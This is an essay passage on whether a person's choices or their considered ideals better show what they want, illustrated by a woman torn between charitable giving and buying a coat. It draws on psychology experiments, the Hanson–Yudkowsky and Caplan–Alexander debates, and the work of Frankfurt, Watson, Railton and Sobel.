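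Danger usually leaves people little time, but haste can also affect behaviour when nobody is at risk. John Darley and Daniel Batson tested this in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973) with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They sent each student to another building to give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man working for the experimenters, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who believed they were already late.

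Of the students about to give a talk on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Textbooks often present the lack of a significant effect as an irony. With only 40 students, however, a difference that large could easily fail to reach significance, and Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data were better evidence for an effect of the parable than against one.

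Darley and Batson were cautious about concluding that the late students cared more about punctuality than about a stranger's suffering. Some of the students who had hurried past looked anxious when they arrived, and some had apparently not realized that the man might need help. The late students were also expected by someone who was counting on them. Batson and colleagues found in 1978 that hurrying reduced helping mostly when students believed that the experimenter badly needed their data. So at least some of those who hurried past may have been torn between helping the stranger and helping the person who expected them.

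In laboratory games, nobody else is waiting for the player's decision. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had groups of four people each decide how much money to put in a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally, so each dollar contributed returned 50 cents to every player. A group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping her own money. Players who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than players who had to wait before deciding, and Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate.

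In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. When the team counted only participants who had kept to the time limits, as the original study's analysis did, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more.

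The second comparison is misleading because it leaves out the people under time pressure who missed the deadline, about two-thirds of that group, without leaving out similar people from the other group. Those who met the deadline were probably different to begin with. They may have understood the game sooner, for instance, or already decided to cooperate.

Amanda Kvarven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants. The experiments encouraged people to rely on intuition, for example by putting them under time pressure or giving them a distracting task. Overall, this slightly increased cooperation, but the effect depended entirely on six experiments that told people to follow their emotions. Without those six, Kvarven and colleagues could not detect any effect, so haste in these games does not seem to reveal that people are more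 generous or more selfish underneath.

### Threats

Someone who hands her purse to a robber shows that she prefers losing it to being shot, not that she wants him to have it. Aristotle described a similar case in which a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm. He wrote that nobody throws goods away just to be rid of them, but any sensible person would do it to save the ship. The choice is evidence that the captain values the lives on board more than the cargo, but not that he has stopped caring about the cargo. The same applies to the imagined gun to the head that some writers use to test what people really want.

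Threats can also make statements less reliable. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005), Melissa Russano and colleagues accused students of cheating on a task and asked them to sign a confession. Some students were innocent. Others had cheated after an assistant posing as another student asked them for help. When the experimenter used no special tactics, 46% of the guilty and 6% of the innocent signed. With other students, the experimenter played down the offence and offered a deal: signing would settle the matter, and refusing would bring in a professor. In that group, 87% of the guilty and 43% of the innocent signed.

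The pressure produced more true confessions and many more false ones, so an observer who saw only the signatures would have had less reason to believe each confession. A system that learned people's values from what they said under threat would have the same problem, unless it knew about the threat and could model its effect.

### Real costs

Ana faces the remaining kind of pressure every payday. In January she imagines giving up a tenth of her income, but on payday she would have to do it.

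In *What we say and what we do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues compared hypothetical and real choices. Participants received money and could keep it or give it up to spare another person painful electric shocks. Most people who were only asked whether they would hurt someone for money said no. When participants believed that the money and the shocks were real, nearly all kept at least some of the money.

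A second experiment complicates the strong case this result seems to make for cynicism about ideals. FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people progressively more detail about the imaginary situation, and their answers moved closer to what people did when it was real. Part of the gap therefore came from how little detail the original question included. Someone who hears "Would you hurt a person for money?" may picture a serious injury and a cruel motive, not a brief shock in a supervised laboratory. Ana's January question also lacks detail, since she asks herself whether she should give to people in need without thinking about the coat.

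Real stakes do not always make people behave worse than they say they would. In a 2014 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, people traded money against real electric shocks for themselves and for a stranger. Most gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves the same shocks. The experiments do not contradict each other, because they differed in several ways, including the amounts and how participants made their choices. People can be willing to hurt a stranger for money and still want more money for it than for hurting themselves.

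Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a live version of the trolley dilemma. In the original thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In their version, participants saw one cage with five mice and another with one. After a countdown, the five would get a painful but harmless shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the one. No mouse actually received a shock. 84% of these participants pressed the button. In a separate group who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would.

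In this experiment, people were less attached to the rule against doing harm when the situation was real. Reducing total suffering is also an ideal, so this is not obviously a failure to live up to one. Participants' answers to standard trolley problems did not predict whether they pressed the button, though they did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the decision. The result may not carry over to human victims, or to cases where the person choosing also has to give something up.

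### Whether pressure has a direction

If pressure stripped away pretence, it should reveal the same kind of motive each time. Hunger, pain and arousal do fairly consistently strengthen the desire for whatever would relieve or satisfy them, but this is different from a general increase in selfishness. In Imhoff and Schmidt's experiments, arousal did not make students more willing to break norms unrelated to sex.

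The other pressures have even less consistent effects. Haste made seminary students less helpful but had no clear effect on how much people contributed in the games. People in danger sometimes save themselves and sometimes go back for strangers. When the consequences were real, people were greedier than they had predicted in one experiment and more willing to redirect harm in another. An observer who knows only that Ana chose under pressure therefore cannot tell in which direction to correct for it.

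There is much less evidence about whether people later stand by what they chose, because most of these experimenters never asked. Read and van Leeuwen, for example, did not find out how many of the employees in their study were glad they had chosen chocolate. The Berkeley men's answers returned to their starting point, so they apparently did not stand by what they had said while aroused, but they had only answered questions and had not acted on their answers. Women are asked about their choices after childbirth, and many are content with the pain relief they had, while others are unhappy that the birth did not go as they intended.

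A person's later approval of a choice made under pressure needs careful interpretation. People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, so some of the approval may be a result of the choice. The person is also usually calm again by then, so treating the approval as final assumes that her calm self has more authority than the one who was hungry or in pain.

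## Why might choices, rather than ideals, show what a person wants?

When someone calmly approves of a choice afterwards, her approval is another statement about herself, and people who distrust such statements would rather go by her choices. Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, economists at George Mason University, have both defended this approach. Hanson argues that people act on their ideals mostly when they benefit from doing so. Caplan argues that when people say they can't help what they do, they usually prefer to do it. On either view, Ana's bank record is a better guide to what she wants than what she said in January.

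### An argument about the word "want"

In July 2003, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about self-deception on the Extropians email list. In *Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?*, Hanson (2003) described two classic ways to find out what people "really" want, by what makes them happy or by what they choose when informed. He used the second to ask whether people want status and power or the good of their tribe. He would inform them briefly and in private, with evidence that would persuade a neutral observer, and see which they chose. He expected most people to choose status. He wrote that they believe they want to do good, but that this belief affects little beyond what they say and the actions that shape how others see them.

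Yudkowsky, by contrast, guessed that most people would choose the good of the tribe or feel guilty about not choosing it, and that the guilt showed which way their wishes would change on reflection. Hanson agreed about the guilt but doubted that it showed this. His doubt seems reasonable, because guilt can lead people to avoid reminders as well as to change their behaviour. Ana could relieve hers by giving more or by no longer opening the charity's letters.

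They also disagreed about how much to tell people. Yudkowsky objected that a person can't be "briefly" informed of something that would overturn her beliefs. An observer would have to work out how she would change, and then how she would react to the changes. Hanson replied that he was only making claims about the kinds of choices people have seen, and nobody has seen a choice made after an upheaval like that. Someone could run Hanson's test on Ana by privately showing her what she spent last year and what the money could have done, then letting her decide about the next payday. But the test can only give her facts she can absorb quickly.

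Yudkowsky then asked why he, or any friend, should contradict people who say that altruism is the most important part of them. His own standard was the deliberative part of the mind, which may be weak but is where he looks for the person he wants to help. Hanson called this the heart of their dispute. He wrote that saying what a contradictory person "really" prefers is partly a choice of definition, and that if Yudkowsky gave no criteria for his choice, there was little left to discuss.

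Hanson has a point that what people say about themselves can't be the reason for trusting what they say, because that is the evidence in dispute. But his own test, which relies on privacy, needs a defence too. Privacy removes the rewards of looking generous, which is an improvement if those rewards distort people's choices. It also removes friends who help people do what they think is right, and their absence may distort choices too. The test does have the advantage that someone who is sure of her own altruism could fail it.

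Hanson also pointed out that people choose differently as voters and as shoppers. Someone may buy foreign goods and vote to ban them. A vote is also a choice, and usually a secret one, so an observer who trusts choices still has to decide which ones to count. In *The End of Hypocrisy?*, Hanson (2003) suggested that people vote for their ideals because a single vote has almost no personal consequences except for the voter's self-image. This is plausible, but it implies that people use ideals to impress themselves as well as others. If Ana wants to see herself as generous, she has a reason to give even when nobody else is watching.

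In *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows for ideals within revealed preference. He argues that consistent moral choices imply moral preferences, and that observers can treat inconsistent ones as consistent preferences plus avoidable error. In Ana's case, observers would still have to decide which months to count as error.

His 2003 follow-up gives a more practical reason to be wary of ideals: they seem to vary more than actions do. Some people's ideals are racial purity, revenge on old enemies or a natural world without humans, and anyone who served people's ideals would have to serve those too. This is a reason not to act on some ideals, but it doesn't show that the people who hold them want something else.

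### Ideals as public relations

Hanson made a fuller case in Overcoming Bias' *Toward Honest Ideals*. The argument has four steps:

1. People follow their ideals more when doing so is cheap, when it serves their other goals, and when people who matter can see, remember and reward it.
2. This pattern is too detailed to be the work of random distractions. It looks like a plan to trade the benefits of a good image against the costs of acting well.
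3. If a company followed its stated ideals only when the publicity was worth it, people would reasonably call its ideals a cynical public relations strategy.
4. Honesty therefore seems to require people to admit that they are "designed" to care about ideals only as far as this makes others like them enough to cover the cost.

The first step is partly conjecture. Hanson lists 16 conditions under which people "probably" favour their ideals more. As evidence for the effect of an audience, he cites a study in which romantic motives made women more helpful in public but not in private, and made men more helpful when they could display heroism or dominance. Some of the other conditions rely on far mode, and the experiments on distance give little support for this.

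Several of the conditions would also hold for sincere people. Someone who loves strawberries buys fewer when the price goes up, and someone who cares about the poor may give less when giving costs more. The conditions about being watched are better evidence for Hanson's view, although the study of romantic motives shows what made people more helpful without explaining why anyone helped in private.

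In the second step, the only alternative to a plan is random distraction, but weakness of will can also follow a regular pattern. Nearly all the Amsterdam employees who switched snacks went from fruit to chocolate, and giving extra weight to the present was enough to produce that pattern. The same weight would make people follow their ideals more when doing so takes little immediate sacrifice or when others can reward them at once, which are two of Hanson's conditions. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson told a reader that he did not deny that people have weak wills, but thought the phrase leaves out most of the interesting detail because their wills are not weak at random.

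Another reader raised the harder case of exercise, which makes people healthier and more attractive but which most people can't keep up. Many also fail to follow their own plans for making money. A plan that weighs image against the sacrifices it requires should do well here, because the ideal, the person's interests and her image all favour the same action. Hanson accepts that such plans often go wrong. But if people fail even at exercise, some of their failures to give may have the same cause.

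The company example in the third step is persuasive because observers already know what companies are for. Owners want profits, and managers who ignore profits may lose their jobs. Hanson expects the objection that a company's spokespeople may sincerely believe in its ideals, and that perhaps nobody in it knows the whole plan. He replies that people can still predict what the company will do and blame it. That is true, but predicting what someone will do and blaming her are different from deciding what she wants so that you can help her. When Hanson first tried the comparison in 2003, with a polluting company, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't use the word "want" for a corporation at all.

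Ana also differs from a spokesman, who can praise clean rivers without giving up any of his own salary. She makes the statement and pays for the gift herself, and she feels bad when she doesn't give. A closer comparison would be a company whose engineers stayed late to reduce pollution that no customer would ever hear about. Few people would call that company's ideals just public relations, even if it still polluted a lot.

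The fourth step infers what a person cares about from what a trait evolved to do. A reader called Manon objected that saying people "really want" their selfish goals is like saying they really want to maximise their genetic fitness. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but plenty of people who feel it use contraception, and they are not confused about what they want. If professing ideals helped Ana's ancestors to make friends, that may explain why she has ideals, but it doesn't mean that friends are what she wants. And if sincere people are more convincing, evolution would have favoured people who really cared about their ideals.

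Hanson could drop the appeal to evolution and rely on how Ana behaves now. If she gave whenever her friends could see and never otherwise, it would be fair to say she wants to give when her friends can see. He also makes a similar, milder claim, that people tend to be mistaken about how much their wants depend on details of the context. That claim is easier to defend than the one about design, and it applies to choices as well as ideals, since Ana's spending also depends on details such as walking past the shop.

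Manon concluded instead that a person is not one agent and that there is no fact about which part's wants are real. Manon still sided with the ideals and wanted to be rid of the selfish part. Hanson replied that people would do well to resolve their inner conflicts rather than fight an internal civil war. Another reader asked by whose standard they would be doing well, since the losing side always wants the fighting to stop.

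Hanson is unsure whether people should admit all this. If people like honesty only because it makes others like them, and the admission makes others like them less, perhaps they should prefer hypocrisy. He tentatively suggests looking for versions of ideals that people can admit serve ordinary ends. For example, he might say that he seeks respect as an economist who consistently suggests efficient deals, without claiming to follow a utilitarian ideal. Similarly, Ana might give 2% and admit that she enjoys being thanked.

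### The gun-to-the-head test

*The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) builds on the work of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a myth. In economists' standard theory, what people do depends on their preferences (roughly, what they want) and their constraints (roughly, what they can do). Flu tightens a person's constraints, since someone who has it can't walk as far in a day. Caplan argues that most mental illnesses are instead extreme preferences that few people share or approve of. On this view, an alcoholic has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things, such as his career and family.

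For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the gun-to-the-head test. If changing a person's incentives is enough to change his behaviour, he could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. An alcoholic who stops drinking at gunpoint could have stopped before, whereas a paralysed man can't walk even at gunpoint. Caplan also cites evidence that milder incentives change behaviour. People buy less of hard drugs when the price rises, and many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will abstain for a moderate payment.

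The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this view since 2009. His 2015 Slate Star Codex reply, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, compares two people who both go home early, can't concentrate and lie in bed. Alice has depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and Bob has flu. Alexander asks why only Bob counts as constrained when both behave the same way.

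Caplan's belated reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, says that flu reduces both ability and desire. When he is ill, he can't lift as much weight and doesn't feel like lifting any. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, responds that being able to lift less isn't why people mind having flu. He once had shingles without a visible rash and scratched constantly, but he would have stopped at gunpoint. Someone with a migraine would likewise go to a loud party if the alternative was being shot. Caplan's test would therefore classify shingles as a preference for scratching and migraine as a preference for dark rooms.

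Alexander's *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023) added cases in which a preference gradually becomes a constraint. Alexander can usually run about 5 km. If a demon made worse and worse threats to keep him running, he might manage 7.1 km and collapse before 7.2. It would be strange to say that he merely disliked running the seventh kilometre but was truly unable to run from 7.1 to 7.2 km, because the difficulty was of the same kind throughout.

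In 2020, Caplan replied that he had acknowledged such grey areas from the start and that they are small. He also thinks the two categories cover every case, because a person who does something either wanted to or had to. So he can accept a cutoff somewhere before 7.2 km. But the runner is complaining about how hard it is to keep going, and under Caplan's distinction nearly all of that difficulty counts as preference.

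Caplan's argument about timing is stronger. In a 2019 post on Econlib, he grants that incentives affect physical illness too, since pressure can make a diabetic lose weight, but says this takes time. "Stop drinking right now or I'm leaving" is a credible threat, while "stop being diabetic right now" is a silly one. A reader who had worked in a psychiatric hospital described a case that fits this argument less well. A doctor told a patient with serious depression, who wanted to leave, that she could go once they could have a conversation without her crying. It took her several more days. Another reader added that someone who could run a fast mile to save their children might not be able to keep up that pace for 600 miles. Similarly, someone who can refuse one drink may not be able to refuse every drink for years.

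Tyler Cowen, another economist, has accused Caplan of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should deal only with behaviour, not inner states. Caplan replied in Bet On It's *Mental Illness and Behaviorism* that the real behaviourists are those who can't imagine that people genuinely want to do weird things. This doesn't answer Alexander's point about migraines. Once Caplan allows that a migraine is a pain as well as a habit of lying in dark rooms, it is hard to see why a craving for alcohol should be only a habit of drinking. He still describes most mental illnesses as extreme preferences in *How Szasz Helps*.

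### Is regret a pretence?

Drinkers often say they wish they could stop, which seems to count against Caplan's view. In 2006 he explained such statements as a way to avoid punishment. A man who loses his family through drinking can keep drinking whatever he says about it, but he gets some pity if he calls himself a fool and horrified looks if he says he likes whiskey better than his wife and children.

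In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), Alexander replied that people fight their habits even when there is nobody to impress. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. Dieters don't usually bring out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, and if they do, they feel guilty. Alexander argued that if a cynic says these people have deceived themselves as well as others, the cynic and the naive observer agree on the facts. Both think the conscious mind produces the professed wish and the unconscious mind produces the action, and they disagree only about which to call real.

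That is true of a cynic who believes in self-deception, but a cynic who thinks people are simply lying predicts that regret and attempts at self-control should mostly disappear in private. Caplan's original explanation was closer to the second view. Alexander's examples count against it, though they come mainly from his own experience and he admits that he could be lying.

In 2015 Alexander described a drinker who goes sober, attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, then has one binge and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. If the man's regret were only a pretense to avoid blame, it would be far out of proportion to that blame. Caplan replied that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers use it without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. He also compared the man to Judas, whom nobody considers ill even though he felt so guilty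 about betraying Jesus that he hanged himself.

The comparison with Judas counts against the idea that remorse proves illness, but it doesn't suggest that remorse is a pretence, because Judas's remorse was clearly sincere. A person can choose freely, get what she preferred at the time and still have cared about what she gave up.

By 2019 Caplan had a better account of regret. He wrote that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. He calls this a meta-preference (or second-order preference) and says it doesn't change their actual preference. This account allows their regret to be real. But pressing the button would also be a choice, and an observer who trusts choices would need a reason to count the choice to drink but not the choice to remove the craving.

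### What a threat can't show

Alexander calls the preferences that people want to have "goals" and the ones they would rather not have "urges". In his example, a woman has looked forward to her child's wedding for years (strength 100), but a migraine makes her want to stay in her room (strength 200), so she misses the wedding and is miserable. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death (strength 9,999) would have made her go. As with the captain's cargo in the storm, the threat would have changed her behavior without changing what she cared about.

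The same sort of arithmetic shows what an observer can learn from the test. Suppose that on payday the coat is worth *s* to Ana and giving is worth *g*, and she buys the coat because *s* is greater than *g*. If someone then attaches a penalty *p* to buying it and she gives the money away instead, the observer learns that she was able to give and that *s* − *g* is less than *p*. If the penalty is death, the observer learns almost nothing about how strongly she preferred the coat, and can't tell whether that preference was a goal or an urge.

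The test works equally well in reverse. In the month when Ana gives, a gunman could make her buy the coat instead, so by Caplan's reasoning her giving was also a preference. Both results are correct, because she can do either.

When a small incentive changes what someone does, it puts a tighter limit on how strongly they preferred their original choice than a large incentive would. Caplan's own evidence therefore fits his view a little awkwardly. If a drinker ranks alcohol above his family and career, it is odd that a moderate payment would make him stop. He may have thought that no single drink would make him lose his family, whereas every drink affected the payment. Or the payment may have worked because it came soon. Either way, the result suggests that his preference for drinking was weaker than "extreme preference" implies.

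### Ana's guilt and the unsigned form

Hanson's argument explains some of Ana's behaviour well. People can hear her in January, but nobody sees her bank statements. If a colleague was collecting for charity the month she gave, that would fit too. His account predicts that she would give more often if the charity published a list of donors and less often if it guaranteed anonymity, and someone could test this. It explains her private guilt less well. Hanson could say that guilt evolved to protect people's reputations, but he could also have explained an absence of guilt, since feeling none would have made it easier to keep the money.

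Caplan's test usefully rules out "I can't afford it" as Ana's reason for not giving, since she does give one month in ten. Caplan thinks she prefers the coat and would prefer to be a more generous person. This leaves room for regret and describes her fairly on payday, but it does not explain why the first preference should count as hers and the second as a mere wish about herself. Her guilt does not prove that the second is her true preference, either. If giving were worth 50 to her and the coat 60, she might feel bad every month and still be right that she preferred the coat.

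Attempts at self-control would be better evidence, especially secret ones. If Ana left her bank card at home on paydays and told nobody, she would be accepting a real inconvenience for her ideal without impressing anyone else. Caplan thinks such attempts are rare. He says that if inner conflict of this kind mattered much, stickK, a website where people stake money on keeping their resolutions, would be a huge technology company instead of a tiny one. Alexander answers that the part of the mind that wins when someone decides whether to diet will also tend to win when she decides whether to use stickK.

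His answer is weaker in Ana's case. If the nearness of the coat is all that stops her, she should find it easy to sign the standing order in January, because signing then would cost her nothing until payday. If the paperwork is all that stops her, she should be willing to sign a form that a friend has filled in and gives her in private.

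## Why might considered ideals have more authority than choices?

Ana's signature on the form would show that she wants to be bound, but it wouldn't explain why her wish to be generous should outrank her wish for a coat. Caplan treats her wish to be generous as a mere preference about preferences, but many philosophers give such wishes more authority. Some hold that the desires a person endorses are more her own than the ones she merely has. Others define what is good for a person as what she would want if she were better informed. These two views can conflict, because Ana might fully endorse her wish to support a certain charity but stop wanting to once she saw its accounts.

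### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compared two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and fights it every time. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other acts on whichever desire is strongest, without considering which one he should act on. Frankfurt called the second addict a wanton, someone who can be clever about getting what he wants but has no view about what he should want. Frankfurt thought that young children and nonhuman animals are wantons too.

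A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug because he thinks knowing what the craving is like would help him treat addicts. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and he might arrange beforehand to make sure that he can't. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" only for wanting a particular desire to lead to action, and he thought that only beings with second-order volitions are persons. Ana has one if she wants her charitable wish to determine what she does on payday. If she only wants to feel more charitable because the feeling is pleasant, she is more like the doctor.

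Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, went further and argued that a desire gives a person no reason to act if he rejects it. For example, a man who loves his son might feel a sudden desire to kill him and be horrified by it. Frankfurt thought this desire gives the man no reason to shoot, whereas some philosophers would say it gives him a weak reason that his other reasons easily outweigh. On Frankfurt's view, a desire only gives a person the problem of whether to accept it. If he accepts it, he gives it a place among his priorities, perhaps a low one. If he rejects it, it gets no place, and even if it overpowers him, it has no more authority than a tyrant.

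This fits the unwilling addict better than it fits Ana. She doesn't regard wanting a warm coat as an alien impulse, and she would be annoyed if her assistant treated it as one. She objects to how often she acts on that desire instead of the competing one. On Frankfurt's account, both desires are therefore hers, and the assistant still has to find out how she ranks them.

Frankfurt's account of caring may help more. When people care about something, they want to go on wanting it, and they feel that they have lapsed if the desire fades. Someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb, by contrast, may be willing to do it but wouldn't mind if the urge disappeared. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* makes the same point about people committed to ending world poverty, who also want to keep their desire to end it. Suppose someone offered Ana a pill that would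 painlessly remove both her wish to give and her guilt. She cares about giving in Frankfurt's sense if the idea appals her, but doesn't care much if she would take the pill with relief. In either case, she would probably spend the next payday's money on herself.

### Why should the higher desire be more her own?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. If a person can be indifferent to which of her ordinary desires wins, she can also be indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins. A third-order desire would have the same problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection, writing that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was arbitrary,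 since refusing to ask further questions does not explain why the desire she stops at is especially hers.

Frankfurt later agreed that there was a problem. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt called his own notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure". His later work relied more on wholeheartedness. A person is wholehearted when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, and no desire of any order opposes this. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's repairs stop the regress, but argues that they don't explain what makes someone a person.

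Wholeheartedness is also of little use when people most need an answer. Ana is wholehearted about neither the coat nor the gift. People can also become wholehearted in disturbing ways. If an advertiser found a way to make her adore coats and forget the poor without regret, she would meet the condition. Frankfurt seems committed to accepting this, because he thought that what matters is how a person defines herself now, however she came to be that way. Someone acting for her would surely want to know how she changed. Voorhoeve, for example, thinks it matters whether coercion or damage to a person's reasoning caused a change in preferences.

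Watson proposed distinguishing valuing from wanting. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, and this judgement can move a person to act. States such as hunger and anger also move people, but independently of what they judge to be good. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent's face with his racket, though neither sees anything good in the act. More often, people see some good in what they want but want it out of proportion to that good, as seems to be the case with Ana and her coats.

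The distinction can also separate people who behave the same way. Watson describes a celibate who thinks that sex has value but that a life without it would be more fulfilling. Another man thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. If both abstain, a record of their choices would not show that the first believes he is giving something up and the second does not.

Watson identifies a person with her values because they make up the standpoint from which she judges everything else. She can reject some of them, but only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all she would have no point of view left. Similar reasoning could support Yudkowsky's appeal to the deliberative part of the mind in his argument with Hanson. But Watson's argument shows only that a person needs some values, not that each of them represents her better than a lasting desire does. In 1987 Watson acknowledged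 that people sometimes fully embrace a course of action without judging it best.

Watson also thought that values must have some influence on action. If a supposed value never influenced what someone did, that would be evidence that she did not hold it. Ana barely passes this test, because she acts on her value in only one month out of ten.

Ana's guilt is weaker evidence than it looks. Watson pointed out that someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even when she sees no justification for continuing it. He counted this aversion to divorce as a desire independent of her judgement. Ana may likewise be repeating her parents' views every January. A friend could check by asking her to defend the ideal. This would work because Watson roughly identified a person's values with the principles and aims she would set out, in a cool moment and without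 self-deception, as part of a good and defensible life.

That definition already favours judgements made in calm moments. Watson noted that a craving can temporarily change what a person thinks worthwhile, and that she is likely to regret the change once she has calmed down. But a woman in labour could reply that being calm distorts her judgement too.

### What a better-informed self would want

A person can calmly endorse a desire that rests on a mistake, such as wanting to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water when it holds bleach. A LessWrong article by crazy88 and a co-author gives this example and traces one remedy to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do.

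Richard Brandt developed the idea in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the right times. Nobody tells her what is worth wanting. But repetition can change desires without correcting any mistake. If Ana pictured hungry children every morning for a month, she might go numb, and it would be odd to conclude that her wish to help them had been irrational.

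In 1986 Peter Railton defined a person's good as what that person would want themselves to want if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

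The definition asks what the informed self would want for the actual person because the two have different needs. In crazy88's example, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no desire to look it up, but would still advise her actual self to do so.

Michael Smith made a similar distinction between the ideal self as an example and the ideal self as an adviser, using Watson's squash player. After the match, a perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if the actual player got that close, he would hit his opponent. He shouldn't follow his ideal self's example, and his ideal self, knowing his temper, would advise him to leave the court at once.

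This makes ideals seem less remote from how people act. An Ana with perfect self-control would simply give the money away each payday, but the actual Ana has tried that without success. An adviser who knew her record might tell her to sign the standing order, avoid the street with the shops, or promise 2% and stick to it. So the advice could differ from both her stated ideal and her choices.

### Lives that must be lived to be known

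David Sobel argued in 1994 that no adviser could be informed enough to judge whole lives. He thought people can assess some lives only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years in a convent, for example, can no longer find out what being young and worldly is like for someone without that past.

An adviser might get around this by living one life, forgetting it, living the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel raised several problems for this idea. Once the adviser remembered everything, she would see each life very differently from how she saw it while living it. The process might also drive her mad. And after experiencing near-perfection, she might think the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might think she would be better off dead than living with severe brain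 damage. That judgement could reflect the contrast with the adviser's own life more than anything wrong with the ordinary person's life.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. People need certain traits to appreciate certain lives, and nobody can have all those traits at once. An adviser who somehow had them all would have a personality so unlike Ana's that it is unclear why the adviser's opinion should count as Ana's own.

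Sobel also noted that people's outlooks change over time, so each person would have a series of informed selves who might give conflicting advice. Voorhoeve gives the example of Paul, who is choosing between art school, which will make him a struggling artist, and business school, which will make him a successful banker with a banker's tastes. Voorhoeve assigns a value of 1 to the outcome Paul now ranks best, being a successful artist with an artist's tastes, and 0 to the worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes. Paul's value for any other outcome is the probability *p* at which he would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives him the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.

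| Outcome | Value to Paul as an artist | Value to Paul as a banker |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's tastes | 0.8 | Not given |
| Successful banker with a banker's tastes | 0.3 | 1 |

Voorhoeve assumes that Paul has already deliberated ideally in both columns, so more information would not settle the matter. People who want to help Paul the banker will judge his life by values he no longer holds if they use the first column, but will ignore his present interest in what sort of person he becomes if they use the second. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure of welfare based on satisfying preferences will have serious drawbacks, and suggests looking instead for a list of goods that people with different views of welfare can all recognise.

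These objections are stronger against ideal advice as a definition of a person's good than as a way of finding out about it. As crazy88 points out, a definition must give a plausible answer in every case, while a method can be useful even if it is only fairly accurate. In the article, several simulated versions of a person vote and bargain over what she should do, so that no single version has to live every life. The article concedes that someone must choose which versions take part, and that they might still look down on ordinary lives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also stressed that a person could have many different idealised selves.

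Ana's question is much smaller than Paul's. She has given in some months and bought something in others, and she knows how each felt. She mainly lacks information about what the charity would do with her money. An informed version of her could learn that without living a thousand lives, though that version might need to live them if Ana were thinking of selling her house and becoming an aid worker.

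### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked why people who think that attitudes make things valuable should care about ideal conditions. Good light helps someone read a watch because the time doesn't depend on what she sees. If value were also independent of what people want, being calm and informed could help them see it. But ideal-adviser theorists usually deny that value is independent in this way. Enoch suspected that they had no good reason of their own to add ideal conditions, and did so only to avoid embarrassing results, such as drinking bleach being valuable.

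Sobel replied in 2009 that information helps a person respond to the actual option. Someone who wants water might reach for a glass of bleach by mistake. If she learns what is in the glass, she has found out what she would be drinking, not an independent fact about what is valuable, and her attitude to drinking bleach is the one that matters. Her attitudes can still make things valuable, as long as they are attitudes to things as they really are.

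I don't think an opponent of idealisation could easily dismiss this reply where information is concerned, but it gives less support to the other ideal conditions. Being calm doesn't give Ana any information about a coat. It might help her picture the options accurately, but in the Amsterdam snack study people who were full misjudged their later wants too. Sobel's reply is therefore a good reason to show Ana the charity's results and a realistic budget, but a much weaker reason to prefer her January mood.

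### Huckleberry Finn

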